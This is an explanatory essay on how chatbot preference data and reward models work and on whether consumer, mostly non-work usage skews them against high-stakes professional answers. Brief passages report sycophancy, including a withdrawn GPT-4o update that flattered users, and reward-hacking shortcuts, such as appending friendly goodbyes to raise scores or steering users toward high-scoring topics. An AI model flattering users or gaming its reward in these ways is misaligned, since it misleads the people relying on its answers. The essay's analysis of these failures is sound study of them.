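# Whose usage shapes chatbot preference data, and what it means for professional use

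## How preference data become a reward model

After training a language model on a large body of text, chatbot developers collect *preference data*, which record which of two or more answers someone judged better, or whether someone approved of a single answer. They use these data to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They call the chatbot being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that turns prompts into answers. A *rater* is anyone, paid or unpaid, whose judgment enters the data.

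One dataset can hold the opinions of very different people. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about how much of a common painkiller a patient may take in a day. Answer A gives a single figure in a warm, confident tone. Answer B gives a range and includes questions about the patient's weight and liver, along with a warning that some cold remedies contain the same drug. A nurse picks B because the figure in A would be too high for a frail patient. Someone chatting for fun at home picks A because it is shorter and friendlier. Each choice makes sense given what the rater wanted from the answer, and each goes into the dataset as one record.

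*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual preference record as a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. This format has no field for the rater's job or for what depended on the answer. The textbook also cautions that these records are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because reasonable raters disagree and some favor confident answers even when they are wrong.

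### From a rating to a trained chatbot

Developers first collect prompts by writing them, buying them from contractors or taking them from real conversations. They then have a model produce two or more answers to each prompt. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers prefer to use answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own patterns and judgments of answers from less closely related models are less useful.

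Raters then compare the answers. Many interfaces offer a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often reduce the result to a plain choice before training, as Lambert notes. For the painkiller question, the nurse may think A is dangerous while the person at home finds it slightly nicer to read, yet their votes count equally. A vote also records only which answer the rater preferred, so one answer would win even if both gave a wrong dose. The choice of losing answers further limits what a model can learn from the votes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, data in which every rejected answer is obviously bad may convey preferences about format or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness.

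To turn votes into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.6 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.1, e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/(1 + 0.33) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about three times in four. Scores of 101.6 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because it depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

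Training goes the other way, from votes to scores. For each record, developers compute a loss, −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), and adjust the reward model's parameters to make it smaller. With the scores above, a vote for A gives a loss of 0.29 and a vote for B gives 1.39, so the less probable vote changes the scores more. If three raters in four choose A, the average loss is smallest when A scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B. If raters split evenly, it is smallest when the gap is zero, so the two painkiller answers get equal scores even though neither the nurse nor the person at home thinks they are equally good.

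In practice a given pair of answers may get only one vote, and much of the averaging happens across similar prompts. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Training it on ten thousand votes about travel and cooking can therefore affect how it scores an answer about drugs. Experiments are needed to show whether that happens and how strongly, because the formula alone can't.

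In the last step, developers use the scores to train the chatbot in a loop. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that at Meta they sampled four answers at a time, selected one by its reward score and updated the model on it, for roughly 10,000 steps.

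Developers usually hold the policy close to its starting point while they do this. In the standard setup, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews, they maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without such a penalty, a policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well. However, the penalty does not correct the scores. If the reward model ranks A above B, training pushes the chatbot towards answers like A, and no rater needs to look at the results along the way.

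A reward model built on preferences is rarely the only influence on a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things, and that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes the resulting behaviour. A skew in one set of ratings can therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on how heavily those ratings are weighted and what the other signals reward.

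### Where the judgments come from

Lambert writes that professional annotators currently produce the preference datasets for the most popular models. A developer contracts with a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions covering priorities and corner cases, and receives the judgments in weekly batches. He puts the cost of a smaller contract at around $500,000. Because the annotators follow instructions, their judgments reflect the developer's guidelines as well as their own taste.

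Public comparison sites instead let visitors choose their own topics and apply their own standards. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one or declares a tie.

Chatbot products also gather *explicit feedback*, which is any judgment a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a written comment. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. Lambert reproduces one pair he received, in which the answers were so similar in content that choosing between them would have been mostly noise. He adds that some developers train on these choices, while others use them only to compare versions of a product. OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

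A *behavioural signal* is something a user does that developers read as a judgment, such as continuing the conversation, regenerating an answer or accepting an edit. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested one such signal, whether the user replies within ten minutes, in *CharacterFlywheel*, their account of how Meta trains its social chat characters. Such signals are plentiful, but their meaning depends on the user's purpose. The ten-minute measure would count an answer as a failure if a nurse got the right dose from it and went back to the patient, but as a success if a bored person kept chatting.

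Thumbs, hearts and replies each apply to a single answer, so they do not directly fit the Bradley–Terry formula, which compares two. Developers can train a yes/no classifier instead. Han and colleagues did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, labelling a response 1 if a user had given it a heart and 0 otherwise. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of responses, so a missing heart is weak evidence of disapproval.

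Some rewards need no judgment from users. If a task has a checkable answer, a program can grade it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a technical report on a recent open model, describes software tasks in which the model writes a patch, a verifier runs hidden tests, and the reward depends on whether the patch passes. For open-ended questions, developers can write a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and have people or a model apply it. They can also have an AI grader compare answers directly. NVIDIA's grader for chat is a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them, and it can follow written principles if developers supply them.

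An AI grader still reflects human taste, because somebody trained or instructed it according to some idea of a good answer. Checkable rewards remove more of that taste, but only for the qualities a program can check. A program could test whether the painkiller answer stays under a published daily maximum, but testing whether the answer should have asked about the patient's liver first would be harder. According to Lambert, the shares of preference data that come from people and from AI are not public for the latest models.

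### Whose prompts, and whose judgments

Users can shape a chatbot by supplying prompts, judgments of its answers, or both. In one part of NVIDIA's recipe, the prompts come from LMArena and from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another company's model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks the one that NVIDIA's chatbot will learn to imitate. Users chose the topics, but their opinions of the answers played no direct part in the selection.

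Meta used both annotators' preferences and users' behaviour to train its social characters. Nie and colleagues drew conversations from real traffic on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and gave many of them to trained annotators, whose preferences supplied the main reward. Users' behaviour had a smaller role. Of the signals the team tried, it kept only replies and thumbs-ups, which it used to help select training examples. What the developer asks raters to judge can matter as much as who they are. These annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, so even a nurse among them could reasonably have picked answer A.

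Han and colleagues kept the two routes separate within one system. Their "Love" reward used prompts from the live product and reactions from its users. Their helpfulness reward was based on annotators' comparisons and applied to a mix of prompts from annotators and the live product. For safety, they used expert annotators and a set of deliberately hostile prompts. DeepSeek (2026) says in the model card for its V4 models that the question–answer pairs used after pre-training came from its own research team, "with a small portion potentially based on user input". That wording suggests users' prompts more than their ratings.

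Prompts matter even when nobody uses the ratings, because they set the range of topics the model trains on. If every rater were a senior pharmacist but every prompt came from leisure chat, the pharmacists would be comparing film recommendations, and the reward model would get almost no training relevant to dosage questions. A dataset of thousands of real dosage questions would have a different problem if its raters could not spot a wrong dose. More data of the same kind would not help in either case, because the first dataset needs different prompts and the second needs different raters.

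It is also unsettled whether the person who wrote a prompt should be the one to judge the answers, a question Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman. People like hearing that they are right, so their judgments may reward *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. But the nurse who asked about the painkiller knows things about the patient that an outside annotator will never learn.

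### Four kinds of use

Concern about consumer data usually starts with the observation that most chatbot messages are unrelated to work. *Non-work use* means messages that a classifier judges unrelated to employment. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which samples messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. Individuals generally manage these accounts, and OpenAI reports on organisations separately. The accompanying data dictionary describes the labels as inferred, so they do not record what users said they were doing.

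Non-work use can be serious. A parent who asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler is not working, but may care more about the answer than most people who ask questions for work. *Casual use* is narrower. It means chat for leisure, curiosity or small everyday needs, where an error does little harm. It can happen at work, as when a nurse asks for a limerick for a colleague's leaving card. *Companionship use* is chat for company, emotional support, romance or role play. It is mostly non-work, but the stakes may be high for a lonely or distressed person, so it does not count as casual use.

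*High-stakes professional use* is work in which a wrong answer can cause serious harm or loss and in which it takes specialist knowledge to notice the error. Medicine, law, finance and engineering all include such work. The need for specialist knowledge matters most for preference data. A rater without medical training can see that a program has crashed but may not recognize a wrong dose, and so may vote for that answer in good faith.

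The question is whether the mix of consumer prompts and judgments makes reward models score answers wrongly in high-stakes professional use, and if so, which feature of the mix is responsible. For this to happen, consumer conversations must enter training in meaningful quantity. Either the people judging the answers must reward things that a specialist would mark down, or professional questions must be too rare for the reward model to learn from. The resulting errors must appear on professional prompts and persist despite any expert ratings, checkable answers and AI graders the developer also uses. A large share of non-work messages is not enough to establish any of these conditions.

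## What people use chatbots for, and whose chats can be used for training

The evidence that most chatbot messages are unrelated to work comes mainly from OpenAI's own logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no person read the messages. The model was told to judge whether each message seemed likely to be part of someone's work, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The researchers checked the model's labels against human judgments of WildChat conversations. By this measure, the share of non-work messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025.

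Work messages also grew over the same year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but non-work messages grew faster, from 238 million to 1,911 million. New users explain little of the change in shares, because the non-work share also rose among people who had joined early. A developer that samples conversations at random will get fewer work prompts in a dataset of a given size as the work share falls, but one that selects the prompts it wants had more than three times as many work messages to choose from in 2025 as in 2024.

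OpenAI has continued the series in its Signals data. Version 3.0, released in October 2026, covers a million messages a month from adults and uses the same classifier instructions. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% of messages in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026.

The 2025 paper's figure of 27% for work in June 2025 comes from an older series, so the higher share in the new series is not evidence that work use has recovered. OpenAI enlarged the sample for version 3.0 and restated the earlier months, and the new series starts higher than the old one. Other reports show no sign of a recovery either. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work messages through December 2025, based on the first Signals release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early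 2026* (2026) says that the balance between work and non-work use in the first quarter continued in line with past trends.

The mix also varies by plan. In September 2026, about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a paid plan. Rijo describes Free and Go as the two tiers whose requests have moved furthest from work, which implies a smaller shift on Plus and Pro. A developer that took its prompts only from free accounts would get a smaller share of work prompts than the average across all plans.

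### How much of it is casual

Very little of ChatGPT's non-work use looked like companionship in 2025. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role play at 0.4%. They contrast this with a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders that placed therapy and companionship first. He built it from Reddit and Quora posts and online articles, and people may be more likely to post about an emotional conversation than about a recipe. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, reported by The Next Web, only 10% of Americans said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

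At the June 2025 volume, 2.3% of messages is still about 60 million a day. The share may have grown since then. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) lists chatting among the uses that have become more common.

Much of the remaining non-work use is for learning or practical help. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of messages in the 2025 paper, and how-to advice made up 8.5%. The classifier labels messages only as work or non-work, so questions from a student revising for an anatomy exam will usually count as non-work, as will requests for film recommendations. It also infers the purpose from the text, so it could easily label a nurse's question about a painkiller as non-work if she doesn't mention a patient or a ward.

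Health is the clearest case of serious non-work use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults. A language model classified each conversation into one of 28 main subjects, based only on the user's side. Health and medicine was the most common subject, at 10.2% of conversations.

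The share was 22%, more than double that figure, when a classifier checked every conversation for health content and counted emotional support as health. Emotional support made up a fifth of this larger group, or about 4% of all conversations. That is more than the 1.9% that Chatterji and colleagues found for relationships and personal reflection, but the two figures differ in definition, country and period, and Rutgers counts conversations while OpenAI counts messages. The panel members also chose to share their chats, and people with something to hide may have been less willing to join.

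In the same panel, about 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. Of those, 53%, or roughly 4% of all conversations, were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Health accounted for 10.2%, so together up to one conversation in seven was on a subject where a wrong answer could do real damage. Some of these will have been trivial, such as a question about stretching before a run, and some serious conversations will have fallen under other subjects.

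People also ask chatbots about serious health matters. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that those who use chatbots for health have reasons that include making diagnoses and learning about lab results or treatments. Nearly all of them found the information helpful, but a patient can find an explanation of a blood test helpful without being able to tell whether it is correct.

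Work use is often routine. Writing made up about 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025. Two-thirds of all writing requests, work-related or not, were to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied. An error in a staff newsletter may be embarrassing, but the sender can usually spot it.

More recent data sort work messages by activity, using categories from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, 21.6% of US work messages concerned making decisions and solving problems, 15.6% thinking creatively, and 11.8% writing up or recording information. These categories are a poor guide to stakes, since choosing a venue for the office party and choosing between two drugs could both count as making a decision. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick,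 Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares measures based on chat logs with a national survey that asked workers about the specific tasks of their jobs, and reports that the chat-log measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities such as these.

Even a high-stakes work message may not come from a specialist. In OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), an analysis of more than 800,000 messages from US users, 43.5% of occupation-specific messages were about tasks that belong to an occupation other than the user's. One of OpenAI's examples is a small-business owner who reviews a contract. The stakes may be high, but the owner judging the answer may be no better at spotting a dangerous clause than someone reading a lease at home. Filtering a dataset for work messages would keep this record even though the rater lacks legal training.

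Work and stakes are therefore separate questions, and a conversation can fall into any of four groups:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Polishing a staff newsletter; writing a limerick for a colleague's leaving card | Checking a patient's dose; reviewing a supply contract; calculating the load on a beam |
| **Non-work** | Finding a film for the evening; planning a party menu | Working out how much fever medicine to give a toddler; answering an eviction notice; seeking help in a crisis |

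OpenAI's classifiers label whether a message is work-related, its topic and what the user wants done, but not what depends on the answer. The Signals figures therefore give the size of the two rows but not of the four cells. They do show that "68% non-work" cannot be read as "68% casual".

High-stakes conversations at work and outside it also have a lot in common. A parent and a nurse may both need to know how a child's weight changes a safe dose, so the parent's prompt could help train a reward model on dosing if someone competent judged the answers. Excluding all non-work conversations would lose prompts like this one.

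### Other chatbots have other mixes

Anthropic's Claude attracts more technical users than ChatGPT. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified a million conversations from February 2026, drawn from the Claude.ai website and the API that developers use to build Claude into their own software. Tasks associated with computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations. In the ChatGPT study, computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, although the two classifiers define their categories differently.

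Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. If work, personal use and coursework cover all conversations, work stayed at about 46%. The rise in personal use resembles the shift seen at ChatGPT, but a classifier like OpenAI's, which has no separate label for coursework, would have shown almost no change.

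Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and says a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. Personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. The tasks most typical of newcomers included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting party food, so at least some of the growth in non-work use on Claude was casual.

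In a later Economic Index report, Anthropic found that personal use accounted for around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, across ordinary chats and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. The weekly average would be a little under 40%. This doesn't show a fall since February, because the sample now includes Cowork and covers a different time of year. At weekends, people write fewer work emails, marketing texts and presentations with Claude, and turn to it more often for emotional support and for questions about their health or investments.

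Both companies' figures exclude companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, which people open specifically for company or role play, and most use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, studied its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They reported in December 2025 that role play accounted for more than half of the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) going to open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and enthusiasts, so this is not a measure of open-weight use in general.

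Chats on a companion app can strongly shape that app's reward model without affecting ChatGPT's. For a chatbot intended for professionals, the relevant mix of uses is the one in the data its developer collects or buys. Industry-wide figures would matter only if developers pooled their data or trained on the same public collections.

### Counting people, tokens or money

How far non-work use predominates depends partly on whether one counts messages or people. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarizes a national survey which found that 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. Work use can spread to more people while its share of ChatGPT messages falls, because the same people may send even more messages about other things. The survey also covered generative AI in general,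 so it could include people who use an employer's account.

Health shows the same gap between the share of users and the share of messages. EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly* reports OpenAI figures showing that health accounts for just over 5% of messages, yet about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users ask about it in a given week. Sampling one conversation per user instead of sampling messages would probably change the share of health questions in a dataset, since heavy users would no longer dominate it.

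Counting tokens instead of conversations would probably raise work's share of usage, because it gives more weight to long tasks. Among work conversations on Claude, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Explanations are the most common product of personal conversations, at 25%, while work conversations most often produce documents and reports.

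Sampling training data by length would not necessarily raise the share of high-stakes work. Anthropic found that conversations matching pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens as those matching statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A question about a drug interaction may take one line to ask and three to answer, so questions like that could make up very little of the sample compared with software projects.

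A company could also have strong commercial reasons to serve professionals well, even when most of its messages come from people using it outside work. OpenAI earns no subscription revenue from its Free plan and, according to Rijo, sells advertising only on Free and Go. Its business contracts bring in money from conversations that the Signals data exclude, and Axios calls enterprise subscriptions key to the company's long-term revenue growth.

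None of these units counts judgments. Someone who sends a hundred messages and never rates a reply may supply prompts but no explicit feedback.

### Where the professional conversations go

Part of the fall in ChatGPT's work share may reflect a change in where people use AI for work. The Signals sample excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. The 2025 paper also excluded the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. When a company buys ChatGPT for its staff, an employee who used to draft reports on a personal account may move that work to the company account and keep the personal one for recipes. The work share of the personal account then falls, even if the employee uses AI for work more than before.

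Coding shows the clearest signs of moving away from chat. Technical help, which covers programming, mathematics and data analysis, fell from 13.5% of consumer ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. OpenAI said in May 2026 that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from chat. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Anthropic's Claude.ai and rose by 14% in its API, where its coding agent Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic.

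Despite the move, daily work messages on the consumer product more than tripled in the year to June 2025. But the move does change the kind of work that remains there. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people on individual accounts are still more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as they are outside it. Outside work, they most often want information.

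Contracts therefore affect which conversations end up in consumer data before any developer starts choosing what to train on. When a hospital buys a business plan, its clinicians' questions are kept out of the consumer logs, but a nurse at a small clinic without a contract may ask the same questions from her own account, where they are logged as consumer data. Whether a conversation is excluded depends more on the employer's size and budget than on the seriousness of the question, so consumer data probably include some high-stakes professional conversations but underrepresent the best-organized employers.

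### What the companies may train on

The conversations that a company's terms and its users' settings allow it to train on make up its *training-eligible pool*. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the end of 2025 drew the main line between consumers and businesses:

| Company | Consumer chats | Business accounts | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eligible unless the user opts out | Not eligible by default | Not eligible by default |
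| Anthropic | Eligible if the user leaves the training setting on | Not eligible by default | Not eligible by default |
| Google | Eligible unless the user turns off saved activity | Not eligible without permission | Eligible on the free tier in most countries, but not on the paid tier |

Companies change these rules. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not ordinarily train on consumer chats. It then asked users to choose whether to allow it, on a screen where permission was already switched on. The new terms also covered Claude Code sessions on personal accounts. Coding sessions may therefore be eligible for training at Anthropic, even though OpenAI's usage figures exclude its own coding agent.

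If a user who had opted out of training clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI's terms still allowed the company to use the whole conversation. This exception is especially relevant to preference data. Anthropic also reserved the right to train on conversations that users sent in with feedback.

OpenAI's usage samples come close to its training-eligible pool because they leave out business accounts and users who opted out. The October 2026 documentation, as Rijo quotes it, still excludes people who "opted not to allow their data to be used for training". The match isn't exact because the samples also leave out users who say they are under 18, and the 2025 paper left out logged-out users, though the terms may allow training on some of those conversations. The samples don't show how the opt-out changed the mix of uses. A lawyer with confidential papers has more reason to opt out than someone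 asking for a recipe, so professional work may make up a smaller share of the pool than of consumer traffic as a whole.

The pool also shows only what OpenAI may use, not what it does use. The company can filter conversations, sample some topics more heavily, buy expert judgments or write its own prompts, none of which would change the usage figures. It also has plenty of work messages to choose from. In June 2025, ChatGPT's consumer plans received a million work messages about every two minutes. Even if half of those came from people who had opted out, about four minutes of traffic would supply a million work prompts for a dataset.

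Competent judgments of the answers are harder to get than the questions. Even if only 1% of work messages contained a high-stakes specialist question, that would have been about seven million messages a day in June 2025. The logs don't show how many of the people who sent them could have recognized a wrong answer.

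## When a skewed mix of data distorts a reward model

A reward model takes the prompt as part of its input, so it can learn to score answers to dosage questions by one standard and film recommendations by another. In the ideal case it learns both standards from any mix of the two. Suppose 99% of the comparisons are about films and 1% are about doses. Training then minimises

0.99 × (average loss on film prompts) + 0.01 × (average loss on dose prompts)

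If the reward model can change its scores on dose prompts without affecting its scores on film prompts, it minimizes the total loss by minimizing the average loss on each type of prompt. Multiplying the dose average by 0.01 reduces its contribution to the total but doesn't change which scores minimize it. If pharmacists prefer an accurate answer to an agreeable but wrong one 80% of the time, the best gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, whether dose prompts make up 1% of the data or half of it.

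A skewed mix of data therefore doesn't distort a reward model by itself, as long as there are enough comparisons of every kind, the model is flexible enough to fit each kind separately, and the raters can judge what they are rating. Theorists often assume that the model is flexible enough. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, for example, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyse one prompt at a time. They assume that the policy can do the best thing on every prompt, and they set aside the problem of estimating preferences on one prompt from votes on similar ones. Developers have to deal with that problem, because a given pair of answers may get only one vote.

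### Few examples and shared features

In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% share is only 100 comparisons about doses, spread over many different drugs and patients. If three pharmacists vote on one pair and each has an 80% chance of picking the accurate answer, the wrong answer still gets most of the votes about one time in ten. The number of professional comparisons matters more here than their share. Deleting nine-tenths of the film comparisons would raise the share of dose comparisons from 1% to 9% without adding any votes about doses.

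The share of the data that each kind of prompt makes up can matter too. Developers may penalise large scores or stop training early to keep the model from memorising its data, and either step can leave the gaps between scores too small on prompts that contribute little to the total loss.

Votes about films can also change the scores of answers about doses if the model relies on the same features, such as warmth or length, for both. Take a very simple reward model that weights two features the same way on every prompt:

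score = a × accuracy + w × warmth

In the casual comparisons, both answers are equally accurate and the warmer one wins 70% of the time, so training sets w to ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. In the professional comparisons, an accurate, plain answer beats a wrong, warm one 80% of the time. That requires a − w = ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, so a is 2.23. With these values, the model fits both sets of votes exactly.

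Suppose, though, that the professionals don't care about warmth at all, and that their preference for the accurate answer weakens in proportion as the error gets smaller. On new comparisons, the model's predictions go wrong:

| Error in the warm answer | Professionals who would pick the plain answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| As large as in the training data | 80% | 80% |
| Half as large | 67% | 57% |
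| A quarter as large | 59% | 43% |
| None | 50% | 30% |

A warm answer with a small error gets the higher score, although most professionals would reject it. More professional comparisons of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model already fits them. Asking professionals to choose between equally accurate answers that differ in warmth would reveal it. With those comparisons added, no single value of w could fit both groups, and each group's share of the data would determine the value the model learned.

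A language model used as a reward model can in principle weight warmth differently for each kind of prompt, but only training experiments can show how much it does so.

### When the records do not show who is judging

A reward model's flexibility doesn't help if its input lacks the relevant fact. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects raters' judgments but that the reward model doesn't receive. A nurse and a person chatting at home could ask about a painkiller in identical words, and the record would not show which of them had voted.

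Suppose, purely for illustration, that professionals prefer the accurate answer to the agreeable one 80% of the time and casual users 30% of the time. If casual users supply a share c of the comparisons, the accurate answer wins

0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c = 0.8 − 0.5c

of them. This falls below one half once c passes 60%. At 68%, the accurate answer wins 46% of the time and the best-fitting gap is ln(0.46/0.54), or −0.16. The agreeable answer then has the higher score for everybody, nurses included. If the input showed who was asking, the same votes would give a gap of +1.39 for professionals and −0.85 for casual users, and the proportions would again make no difference. A developer could also give the professional votes more weight, but only if the records showed which votes those were.

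The next stage of training can magnify even a small gap like −0.16. When developers maximise average reward minus β times the KL term, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the agreeable answer becomes about five times as likely as the accurate one, so a 54–46 split among raters becomes a split of roughly 83–17 in what the chatbot writes.

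In September 2026, about 68% of messages in OpenAI's consumer sample were unrelated to work. That figure counts messages rather than ratings, and it includes serious questions such as the parent's about fever medicine, so it doesn't put ChatGPT's reward models past the 60% line. If 68% of comparisons were also unrelated to work, at least 88% of those would have to reflect casual tastes for the ranking to flip, assuming none of the work comparisons did. If only half of them did, c would be 34% and the accurate answer would win 63% of the time.

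The distortion also depends on casual users' share of the votes within each group of comparisons that the reward model cannot tell apart. A question that mentions a patient's kidney function and current prescriptions probably comes from a clinician, so casual users may supply very few of the votes on prompts like it, whatever their share of the whole dataset. If a question asks only for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, their share could be well above 68%.

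The threshold also depends on the preferences. If casual users chose the accurate answer 45% of the time instead of 30%, they would need to supply 86% of the comparisons to reverse the ranking. If they chose it at least half the time, no mix would reverse it.

### Raters who cannot spot the error

An answer that gives the wrong dose can win most comparisons even if every rater wants the right dose. Suppose 10% of raters recognise the error and always reject that answer, while the rest miss it and judge by tone, choosing the accurate answer only 30% of the time. The accurate answer then wins 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%, of comparisons. It would win a majority only if at least 29% of raters recognised the error.

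If the other 90% flipped a coin instead, the accurate answer would win 55% of the time, a small gap but in the right direction. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if hidden influences add independent random noise with the same distribution to the value of every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. A shared liking for a confident tone is not random noise of this kind because it favours the same type of answer each time.

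More votes from the same people would only reinforce the wrong ranking, and labelling the prompts as professional wouldn't correct it. The amount of casual chat in the data has little to do with this problem, except that casual users may be less likely to know enough to judge a specialist answer.

### Scores that depend only on the prompt

One might also worry that a reward model trained on consumer data will simply give higher scores to leisure topics, and so push the chatbot away from work. Pairwise comparisons rule out the simplest version of this. Split the score of answer y to prompt x into two parts:

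r(x, y) = s(x, y) + g(x)

Here g(x) is a bonus that depends only on the prompt. When the model compares answers A and B to the same prompt, the bonus cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = s(x, A) − s(x, B)

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only this difference, so the votes contain no information about g.

The bonus also cancels out when developers train the policy by comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers about films score 5.2 and 4.8, and two about tax score 1.2 and 0.8. Both better answers lead by 0.4, so training favours them equally strongly. The chatbot can't earn the higher scores by answering a film question instead, because the user has asked about tax. Methods that sample only one answer per prompt get the same result on average, although the bonus adds noise.

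Thumbs and hearts rate single answers, so a classifier trained to predict them learns that some topics attract more hearts than others. That difference also cancels out when developers later compare the classifier's scores for answers to the same prompt.

The distortion no longer cancels out if developers compare scores across different prompts. Picking the best of several answers to each tax question avoids this problem. But keeping only training data that scores above 4 would remove every tax question in the example, including those with excellent answers.

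An answer can also make the conversation look like a type that users rate highly. The reward model reads the answer along with the prompt, so if friendly goodbyes tend to appear in conversations with many hearts, adding one to a tax answer may raise its score. The bonus then no longer depends only on the prompt, so training can increase it. Han and colleagues observed such a shortcut at Meta. When training uses whole conversations, the policy could also increase its reward by steering users towards topics that score well, because its answers influence what they write next.

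### Three or more answers

When a prompt has only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one with more votes, but with three or more, the ranking also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on data with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*. They define an answer's Borda count as the probability that raters prefer it to another answer, averaged over every answer in the pool, with the answer's comparison to itself counted as one half. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to any answer.

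Imagine three answers to a dosing question, with values from an example in their paper. A full calculation is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the other 40%. A short summary is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the rest. Advice to read the leaflet is worth 2 to everyone. If all raters pick the answer they value more, the calculation beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, and the summary beats the leaflet advice 90% of the time. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these win rates, with the lowest score set to zero, gives the last column:

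| Answer | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| Short summary | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Advice to read the leaflet | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

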